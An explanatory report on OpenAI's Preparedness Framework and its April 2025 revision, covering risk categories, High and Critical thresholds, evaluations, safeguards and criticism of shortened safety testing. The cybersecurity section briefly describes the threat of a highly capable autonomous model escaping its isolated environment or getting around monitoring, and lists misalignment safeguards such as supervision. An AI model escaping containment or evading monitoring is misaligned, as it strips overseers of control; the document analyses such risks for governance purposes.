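# OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework

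## What is the Preparedness Framework, and how did its first version work?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when one of its AI models is dangerous enough to need special precautions. Depending on the danger, OpenAI must take these precautions before it releases the model or while it is still building it. The policy covers only catastrophes, not everyday chatbot failings such as wrong or offensive answers. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, set the threshold for catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025.

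Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was working on a third version of the framework after a model called Astra came close to Critical, the most serious cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December. It was still rating models under the existing framework in November, when it gave a Critical rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

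### Frontier safety frameworks and their vocabulary

Several AI developers have a policy of this kind, usually called a frontier safety policy or framework ("frontier" means the most advanced models of the day). METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The core of most of these policies is a promise that if a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company will not release it, or not develop it further, until certain protections are in place. Companies began making these promises voluntarily, but California has since passed a law that requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

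The "if" in the promise depends on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. A tester might ask a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system, or to work out why a virology experiment failed. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Trying to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools, more generous settings or further training.

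OpenAI (2025) shows how much this matters in its system card for o3-mini, a small model released that January. In one test the model had to order synthetic DNA online. A research version without safety training succeeded 92 per cent of the time when testers gave it a web-browsing tool from an outside firm, but never without it. Testing the model only without the tool would have underestimated what a better-equipped user could do. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

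A safeguard, which the 2023 framework called a "mitigation", is anything that lowers the risk from a capability. OpenAI can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, give access only to customers it trusts, or guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The safety-trained version of o3-mini, using the same browsing tool, completed none of the DNA orders. A system card is the public document OpenAI issues with a model to summarise its tests and safeguards.

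### Four categories, four levels

In the 2023 framework OpenAI tracked four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity, meaning use of the model to attack computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the field abbreviates to CBRN;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
- model autonomy, meaning the ability to act, acquire resources and survive without human direction.

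The last two categories were broader than their names suggest. OpenAI put tests for deception under persuasion, and both self-replication and AI research under autonomy, reasoning that a model able to improve AI systems might improve itself. The company chose the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It expected the list to be incomplete, and gave its staff the ongoing task of looking for "unknown unknowns", new categories that might need adding.

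Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI defined the levels separately for each category. In CBRN, for instance, a model reached Medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, and High if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field or enabled an expert to develop a new threat. OpenAI called its estimates of these thresholds speculative. A model's overall rating was the highest it received in any category, so a single High rating triggered the precautions for High even if the other three categories were Low.

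### The Scorecard

OpenAI planned to record the levels in a Scorecard, a table with a row for each category and columns for the risk before and after mitigations.

To fill the first column, testers looked for what OpenAI called the "worst known case". They were to test base models with tailored prompts, and versions that OpenAI had specially trained for the misuse in question, without mitigations. OpenAI promised to run these tests before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. For the second column, testers repeated the evaluations on the model with its safety measures in place. The first score would guide how tightly OpenAI secured a model, and the second was meant to show the combined effect of the model's capabilities and safety measures.

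Under this design, the post-mitigation level could not always be a test score. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests will change its score, but restricting access to trusted customers, which OpenAI also listed as a possible mitigation, leaves the model unchanged, so it will score the same. Somebody had to judge how much restricting access reduced the risk, and the 2023 framework had no method for doing so.

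When OpenAI published the framework, the Scorecard was only a template, with sample ratings and with "X%" and "Y%" in place of test results. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, complained at the time that OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day even though every evaluation in it was illustrative and no actual Scorecard existed.

### The three safety baselines

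The levels mattered because of three commitments, which OpenAI called safety baselines:

1. Asset protection. If a model reached at least High before mitigation in any category, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security to prevent theft of the model. The hardening had to be complete by the time the model reached High.
2. Restricting deployment. OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below.
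3. Restricting development. OpenAI would develop further only models with a post-mitigation score of High or below.

The security rule used the score before mitigation because someone who steals a model can get around the developer's protections, so the risk from theft depends on what the model can do without them.

The other two rules used the score after mitigation, so a model that was High before mitigation could still go on sale if mitigations brought it down to Medium. A model that was Critical before mitigation could still be developed further if mitigations brought it down to High, but OpenAI would also need dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Work that made a model safer could continue whatever its score.

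Low and Medium set off none of the three baselines.

### Who decided

Under the 2023 framework, a Preparedness team designed and ran the evaluations, kept the Scorecard and sent its findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG, whose members came from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. Its chair then forwarded the case to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated, and copied the board of directors. Leadership made the decision, but the board could review it and, if necessary, reverse it or order a different course.

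The SAG was strictly advisory. Leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI said explicitly that the SAG had no power to "filibuster". Only the board could overrule the chief executive, and it received the documents without having to request them.

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with two hypothetical cases. In the first, the Preparedness team rates a newly trained model High in persuasion, and the SAG chair accepts the evidence. Under the baselines that then apply, OpenAI may not deploy the model until mitigations bring it down to Medium, and it must secure the model against likely thieves, here foreign disinformation groups. The SAG agrees on a set of mitigations, leadership approves them, and the board does not overturn the decision. Testing continues until an outside audit confirms that the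 model is at Medium ("assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found"). In the second case, the team discovers a better prompting technique and forecasts that a model still in training will be Critical in cybersecurity within six months. That forecast alone means OpenAI may not continue training the model until sufficient mitigations are ready.

The 2025 framework kept the basic decision process. The SAG makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post of 18 November 2026, names the same bodies but says the company's risk determinations "may" go to the SAG. That is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the SAG reviews test results before deployment. However, the post does not amend the policy, and the wording might not be significant.

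### The old system at work: o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI rated the o1 family Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The models wrote arguments about as convincing as those of human writers, and they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. METR gives the same reason for the biological rating.

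o1's highest rating in any category was Medium, so its overall rating was Medium. The framework therefore didn't require OpenAI to harden its security, which became mandatory only at High. It allowed OpenAI to deploy models rated Medium or lower, so OpenAI could release o1 and continue developing it. If the biological rating had been High, OpenAI would have had to secure the model against theft and delay its release until mitigations brought the rating back down to Medium.

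The distinction between helping experts and helping novices was therefore important. The o3-mini system card, from four months later, gives more detail on how OpenAI drew it. The Preparedness team used "indicator" evaluations, which matched test results to possible risk levels. When a model met or approached an indicator, the SAG studied the data further before settling the level. The team found that o3-mini, like o1, could help experts with planning. It kept the model below High, reasoning that creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skill, which the model could not supply to someone who lacked it.

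For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI had ten experts question a version of o3-mini without safety training and rate each conversation against the framework's levels. They rated 61 of the 123 conversations Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Additional expert reviewers later lowered all eight High ratings. When testers gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version with safety training, it mostly refused, and all its responses were rated Low.

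Despite these results, the SAG gave o3-mini the same risk levels after mitigation as before, "to err on the side of caution". This didn't affect the release, since OpenAI could release a model rated Medium anyway. If the model had been rated High, the same choice would have blocked its release, and the SAG would have had to say how much the refusals reduced the risk.

The table shows o1-preview beside o3-mini and an earlier model, GPT-4o, whose levels come from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

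| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Medium |
| Overall | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The overall rating stayed at Medium for all three models, while the number of categories at that level rose from one to three. None was rated high enough for a baseline to restrict it. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. By that account, OpenAI replaced the limits on deployment and development before it had needed them to hold back a dangerous model.

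## Why did OpenAI rewrite it in April 2025?

OpenAI opened the 2025 framework with four reasons for the rewrite. The best supported is that it expected its models to become much more dangerous soon and would need reliable safeguards. The company also had a commercial interest in rules that let it release models quickly, but the public record does not show how much that interest influenced the rewrite.

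OpenAI's four reasons were:

1. Stronger models would need safeguards, and these take more planning than tests do. Measuring what a model can do is a narrower job than building protections, which needs people across the company to work together.
2. OpenAI was releasing models more often, so it needed evaluations that "scale", meaning ones its staff could repeat for every release. It would check these automated tests with slower inquiries from time to time.
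3. More companies were building frontier models. OpenAI thought this made it more important to share its latest thinking and contribute to common work on safety.
4. OpenAI and the rest of the field had spent a year working with safety frameworks, and had a clearer idea of which risks to prioritise and how to approach them.

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the company wanted to put more of its effort into protecting against the gravest dangers. She said the framework was meant for catastrophes and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

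### Why reasoning models sped up releases

OpenAI's second reason depends on a change in how it improved its models. Previously, it made better models mainly by pre-training larger ones, which means training them on a huge body of text with more computing power. Each big improvement therefore needed a long and expensive training run.

With reasoning models, OpenAI could train one of its existing models further by reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem step by step, a grader scores the result, and the training makes the model more likely to reason in ways that score well. OpenAI could also let a finished model think longer before answering, which uses more computing power per question but requires no new training.

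Deep research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, is an example of this. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company built the product on an early version of its o3 model. OpenAI trained the model on browsing tasks, some with a known correct answer and others with a marking guide, and used another model to grade its work. Even without web access, the trained model scored nearly three times as high as o1 on university-level hacking exercises. It was the first OpenAI model rated Medium for cybersecurity.

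By contrast, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 in its system card as the company's largest model yet, produced with more pre-training. OpenAI found no significant increase in safety risk over its existing models. This comparison covers only two models, but it fits OpenAI's view that reasoning was behind the recent gains in capability.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, OpenAI said it could now improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs", so its evaluations had to keep up. The 2023 framework was poorly suited to these improvements because it tied some of its testing to growth in computing power. Months of expert testing might fit between two large training runs, but if a better model is ready every few weeks, the same testing will either delay releases or fall behind them.

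Less training does not necessarily mean little training, however. OpenAI itself described the reinforcement learning behind o3-mini and its relatives as "large-scale".

### From January to April 2025

The revision came in the middle of a busy few months:

- **31 January:** OpenAI published the system card for o3-mini.
- **25 February:** It published the system card for deep research, which some customers had already been using for weeks. It warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.
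- **27 February:** It published the system card for GPT-4.5.
- **Late March:** Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, left that role for another job at the company. He announced the move about three weeks later, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.
- **11 April:** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.
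- **14 April:** OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- **15 April:** It published the 2025 framework.
- **16 April:** It released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published their system card the same day, the first under the new framework.

In February, OpenAI warned that several biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would take them over the threshold for High. It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future" and said it was investing more in safeguards.

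The test results behind the warning were mixed. One test had 350 questions about why virology experiments had gone wrong. A research version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62 per cent when it could browse the web, above the average human score of 40 per cent. In another test, models had to find and fix errors in 108 laboratory protocols. The best version of deep research scored 28 per cent, below the median of 42 per cent among 19 scientists with PhDs.

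By April the gap on the protocol test had narrowed. OpenAI found that one version of o3, with web access and without the usual refusals, beat the median scientist. No other version of o3 or o4-mini it tested did, and none matched the scientists' consensus score of 54 per cent. OpenAI repeated its February warning in the new system card, but the SAG concluded that neither model had reached High.

### Reports of shorter testing

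Four days before OpenAI released the new framework, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers feared the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to the Investing.com summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the shorter window "reckless" and argued that this was the time for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

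The sources also said that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, but had done so only with older, less capable models. They also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved before development ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a later version.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. The company also said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that no common standard required the special training. When Obsolete asked about the story on 15 April, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework, called OpenAI's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that the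 descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair.

The complaint about time has some independent support. METR, the testing organisation, evaluated early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. METR called this "a relatively short time" and said it had tried only simple ways of equipping the model for its tasks, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It thought more effort would have produced higher scores.

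The comparison with GPT-4 may still exaggerate the change. OpenAI says it ran automated tests on o3 and o4-mini throughout their training and again just before release, so its own testing could have lasted much longer than the period it gave any one tester. But this only partly answers the complaint, because outside experts look for problems that automated tests miss, and they need time with the model to find them.

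The Financial Times report probably did not prompt the rewrite, because work on the new framework was probably under way before the report appeared. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela, who left his post in late March, had been closely involved in preparing the framework. OpenAI may have chosen the publication date with the criticism in mind, but there is no direct evidence of that.

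### What OpenAI took from Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI acknowledged two debts to competitors, both in footnotes to the 2025 framework.

Two internal reports replaced the Scorecard, and OpenAI gave them as an example of what it had learned from other companies' frameworks. The Capabilities Report sets out the evidence on what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report sets out the protections against misuse or loss of control. OpenAI wrote that its adoption of these reports "parallels" Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, that company's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework.

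The other concerns the test for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the possible harm is severe enough;
- the harm would not be possible in the same way without frontier AI;
- the harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

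OpenAI said these criteria were "informed in part" by Meta's Frontier AI Framework, but it did not say which of the five it took from Meta or what it had changed.

### How well do the reasons hold up?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that OpenAI would soon need serious safeguards. It issued its biological warning seven weeks before the revision, and later events supported it. Fortune (2025) reported that Heidecke said in June he expected some of o3's successors to reach High. On 17 July, only three months after the revision, OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), about a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI was treating the model as High in biology and chemistry, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). These were all OpenAI's own judgements, but it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that would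 bring extra obligations.

The same forecast gave OpenAI a commercial reason to change the rules. The 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model still rated High after mitigation, while the 2025 framework lets it sell a model that keeps its High capability if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI was replacing the old limit just as it expected the limit to matter. The change could still be reasonable, because a company preparing to release its first High model safely would have needed a way to judge safeguards such as restricted access, and the old framework didn't provide one.

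The claim about more frequent releases is also true. OpenAI released o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, and then o3 and o4-mini together, in about eleven weeks. However, OpenAI treated this pace as something testing had to adapt to, when it was partly the company's own choice. It could have kept the slower tests and released fewer models. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the hurry, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, also described the o3 launch as an attempt to stay ahead of rivals.

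Apart from speeding up releases, automated tests have a safety benefit. Staff can run them repeatedly while a model is still in training, so they may notice a dangerous ability earlier. Neither this benefit nor the pace of releases shows whether the tests are good enough to replace some of the slower work.

OpenAI's point about the growing number of developers is a weaker explanation. Competition was clearly intense, but wanting to share ideas would explain why OpenAI published a framework, not why it changed the contents. OpenAI's record on sharing was also uneven that spring, since it published the deep research system card weeks late and never planned one for GPT-4.1. Competition affected the rules more directly through a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

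OpenAI had learned something about testing from experience. In February it found that its hacking exercises were too unlike real attacks, because each had a single clear goal and signalled to the model that there was a weakness to find. OpenAI said it would build a simulated network for more realistic tests, and by April it had one. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete an attack on it without being given part of the solution. But OpenAI had not yet rated any model High, so it had much less experience with the safeguards central to the new framework.

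Some critics thought commercial pressure mattered more than the stated reasons. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety." Commenting only on the decision to stop tracking persuasion, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

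The public evidence cannot show whether OpenAI rewrote the framework for safety or commercial reasons, because both motives would have led to several of the same changes. For example, OpenAI would want a better way to judge safeguards for models with High capability whether it was worried about their risks or eager to sell them. An outsider could tell the motives apart only by seeing the earlier drafts, the Safety Advisory Group's advice and any discussion among OpenAI's leaders of how the new rules would affect planned releases.

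## What do High and Critical mean, and what does each require?

The 2025 framework sets two thresholds for a model's capabilities, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it from theft and, in two of the three Tracked Categories, add other safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

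Both thresholds refer to "severe harm", by which OpenAI means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that crippled a country's banks could therefore count even if nobody died.

The law sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework does. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold, but would not be severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. For biology and cybersecurity, however, OpenAI copied the High and Critical definitions into the new document almost word for word, as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3".

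### Making an old danger worse, or creating a new one

A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. It reaches Critical when its capabilities present a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

For example, some trained people can already make certain known pathogens. If a model lets many less skilled people do the same, an attack becomes more likely, but doctors and governments have some idea of what they would face. If a model helps an expert create a pathogen unlike any known one, there may be no vaccine, test or emergency plan for it.

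OpenAI judges these capabilities separately from its safeguards. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so a model can be rated High even if the released version refuses every dangerous request. Good safeguards can make a High model safe enough to release, but the model is still rated High.

### The six thresholds

OpenAI applies both thresholds to each of its three Tracked Categories. Where a threshold has two conditions joined by "or", a model needs to meet only one.

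| Category and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical: High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Apply security controls; have misuse safeguards before external release |
| Biological and chemical: Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls; contribute to pandemic preparedness |
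| Cybersecurity: High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of security flaws | Apply security controls; have misuse safeguards for external release and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use; contribute to cyberdefence |
| Cybersecurity: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
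| AI self-improvement: High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had gained a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply security controls |
| AI self-improvement: Critical | Fully automate AI research | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

The table mentions three kinds of protection:

- **Security controls** guard the model against thieves and disloyal staff. OpenAI must strictly limit access, have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep staff on call around the clock and bring in outside auditors.
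- **Misuse safeguards** stop people from using the model to cause severe harm. For every plausible route it knows of, OpenAI must show that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.
- **Misalignment safeguards** deal with a model that causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI can argue that the model is unable to act alone, has good values, reliably follows instructions, is under effective supervision, or lacks the access it would need to do damage.

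OpenAI says it "will require" the security practices on its list. It describes its lists of safeguards against misuse and misalignment as illustrations, so it has more freedom to choose which of those safeguards to use.

### Biology and chemistry

To reach the High threshold, a model must help "novices" do something they could not have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

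ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so OpenAI can't place a model below High just because a rival's chatbot already offers the same help. When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) later judges whether the safeguards are good enough, it does consider how much risk other companies' models already pose.

A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a threat comparable to a new "Class A" agent, meaning a pathogen that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. OpenAI thinks such an agent could kill millions. A model also reaches Critical if it can run laboratory equipment and complete the entire process of making a biological threat without human involvement. In that case the pathogen can be a known one, because the new danger is that an attacker would no longer need skilled people.

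OpenAI looks for different skills at each level. It believes a novice's main obstacle is hands-on laboratory work, so it tests for High by having models work out why experiments failed. It tests for Critical mainly through biological design tasks. In one of these, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models predict how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through a protein found in 35 mammal species. Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, both well below the 0.75 that OpenAI had provisionally chosen as a sign of Critical capability. Astra also fell short on the other three design tests in current use, and OpenAI rated it High in this category.

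OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but uses biological tests to set the level for the whole category, because it thinks a biological attack could be worse. A model with unusual skill in chemistry alone might therefore get too low a rating.

### Cybersecurity

At High, OpenAI worries mainly about the number of attacks. A model that automates human hackers' work could let criminals carry out many more attacks of a familiar kind, faster than defenders can respond.

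At Critical, the attacks themselves are more dangerous. The model can create "zero-day exploits", working attacks on flaws that defenders do not yet know about, for many well-protected systems on which society depends. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out an attack when given only a goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first Critical model.

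The boundary is partly a matter of judgement, because a High model can attack "reasonably hardened" targets and a Critical model can attack "hardened" ones, and OpenAI defines neither term. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially this one. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, feared that High was set too high and that models might move quickly from there to Critical. By the company's own ratings, the move was quick. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical about seven months later.

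Cybersecurity is the only category in which High requires safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reasons that a model that has strong hacking skills and can work for long periods without direction might escape its isolated environment or get around monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and control every other risk. The requirement covers "large-scale" internal use because this could happen before any customer has access. But OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale", and the wording leaves it unclear whether a High model that can't work for long periods without direction needs the safeguards.

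thezvi asks why the same rule doesn't apply to the other categories, since OpenAI itself acknowledges that several of them involve a risk from misaligned models. OpenAI partly covers this gap elsewhere in the framework. If a model can carry out a long attack without human direction and is High in any category, OpenAI's planned response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. That would include a model rated High only in biology. However, OpenAI calls this a "potential response", which is weaker than the requirement for cybersecurity.

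### AI self-improvement

The High threshold for self-improvement is based on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers overall. As thezvi points out, a model could be as useful as a good engineer without being able to do an engineer's whole job. He also questions the 2024 baseline. He thinks OpenAI's models were already very close to High in April 2025 if judged against 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses for biology.

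High here doesn't fit the general definition very well, because faster research does not by itself lead to mass death or economic ruin. OpenAI treats it more as an early warning, and says that by the time a model reaches High, the company must have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

This may explain why OpenAI lists only security controls as the required response. A customer who asks for help with machine learning is not obviously dangerous, but a thief could use a stolen model to speed up a rival AI programme. thezvi objects that OpenAI could sell access to such a model with no other protection, though he doubts it would sell anything close to a superhuman researcher, because that would help its competitors. OpenAI also requires any High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but it does not say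 what this adds for self-improvement.

In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra was still below High. In one test, models had to track down 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, below the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High capability.

Two months later, there was evidence that OpenAI's newest models might be closer. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That comparison closely resembles the wording of the threshold. But the survey was small and measured preferences, not how much more work the researchers got done.

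Other figures are mixed. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A very good engineer would presumably do better, but agents can make up for some of their failures by doing more work. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026).

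A model reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI gives two ways to recognise this. The leading indicator, so called because it should appear early, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that models improve by a whole generation in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the improvement from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. If four weeks is a fifth of the time needed at the 2024 pace, a generation took about 20 weeks at that pace. In three months, OpenAI would make about three such improvements at the faster pace, compared with about two thirds of one at the 2024 pace.

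OpenAI could therefore be three generations further on before it could confirm that it had reached the threshold. thezvi makes a similar calculation, but thinks the number would be at least four, because each new model would help build the next. He argues that confirmation would come far too late to be useful. He has been told that this test is only a backup, which fits OpenAI's description of it as a lagging indicator. The backup matters less if OpenAI recognises a superhuman research agent in time, but a model could greatly speed up research before it outperformed the best human scientists.

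The 20-week baseline is also imprecise. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 about seven months later, in April 2025, and one fifth of that gap is roughly six weeks rather than four. OpenAI does not say which dates it used or how large an improvement has to be to count as a generation.

This threshold could become relevant to OpenAI's own plans. According to Fortune, OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If that system were also superhuman, it would reach the Critical threshold under the 2025 framework. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its reports on research automation did not mean it intended to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.

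### What OpenAI must do at Critical

In all three categories, the main rule for Critical is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt includes private development, which could continue if the model were only unfit for release.

The word "specified" means OpenAI can end the halt without making the model less capable. To do so, it must decide what protection would be adequate. After that, its general rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not set a Critical standard for any category. It said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

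thezvi knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical capabilities, and argued that any pause had to come before a model acquired them. OpenAI's text goes some way towards this. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that already have. But a forecast does not clearly trigger the halt itself.

### How OpenAI decides which dangers to track

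The High and Critical thresholds apply only to dangers that OpenAI has chosen to track. To meet its criteria for tracking, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm is net new if people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, or if AI would make it larger, cheaper to cause, or possible for a new kind of attacker.

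The criteria help OpenAI concentrate on a few dangers it can test for. thezvi objects more broadly that a company cannot prepare for very capable AI by defending only against threats it can describe in advance. A danger that is hard to measure because researchers don't yet understand it could still be large.

### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so it is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and argued that many of them need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards that help people tell where content came from. It still forbids using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations after release.

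OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion fails. The most likely is the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because a propaganda campaign usually takes time to work, and other people can expose it or argue against it. Persuasion is also hard to measure. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn considered the change reasonable, partly because harmful persuasion is difficult to test for before release. He also thought persuasion was a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

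The main objection is that extreme persuasion could be impossible to reverse. Manipulated people might not want to undo the harm, thezvi argues, because the model would have convinced them that nothing was wrong, and possibly that it was not dangerously persuasive. The 2023 framework rated a model Critical in persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. He doubts that any response by society could cope with such a model.

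Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. This is a good reason for safeguards, but it does not show that the harm would be severe in OpenAI's sense.

OpenAI's argument is stronger for ordinary propaganda than for a model that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Monitoring can catch an influence campaign after release, but that might be too late to discover that a model has such an extreme ability. OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, which would have committed it to developing better tests without setting a threshold it could not yet measure.

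Legal requirements led OpenAI to return to the subject in May 2026, when it included "harmful manipulation" among the risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. But it called its approach "exploratory", set no capability levels and repeated that monitoring after release might be the best response.

### The Research Categories

OpenAI put five other capabilities into Research Categories. It promised to study how each could cause harm, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. None of the five has a High or Critical threshold, but OpenAI listed what it might do if a model showed one of these capabilities.

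| Research Category | What it means | OpenAI's potential response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
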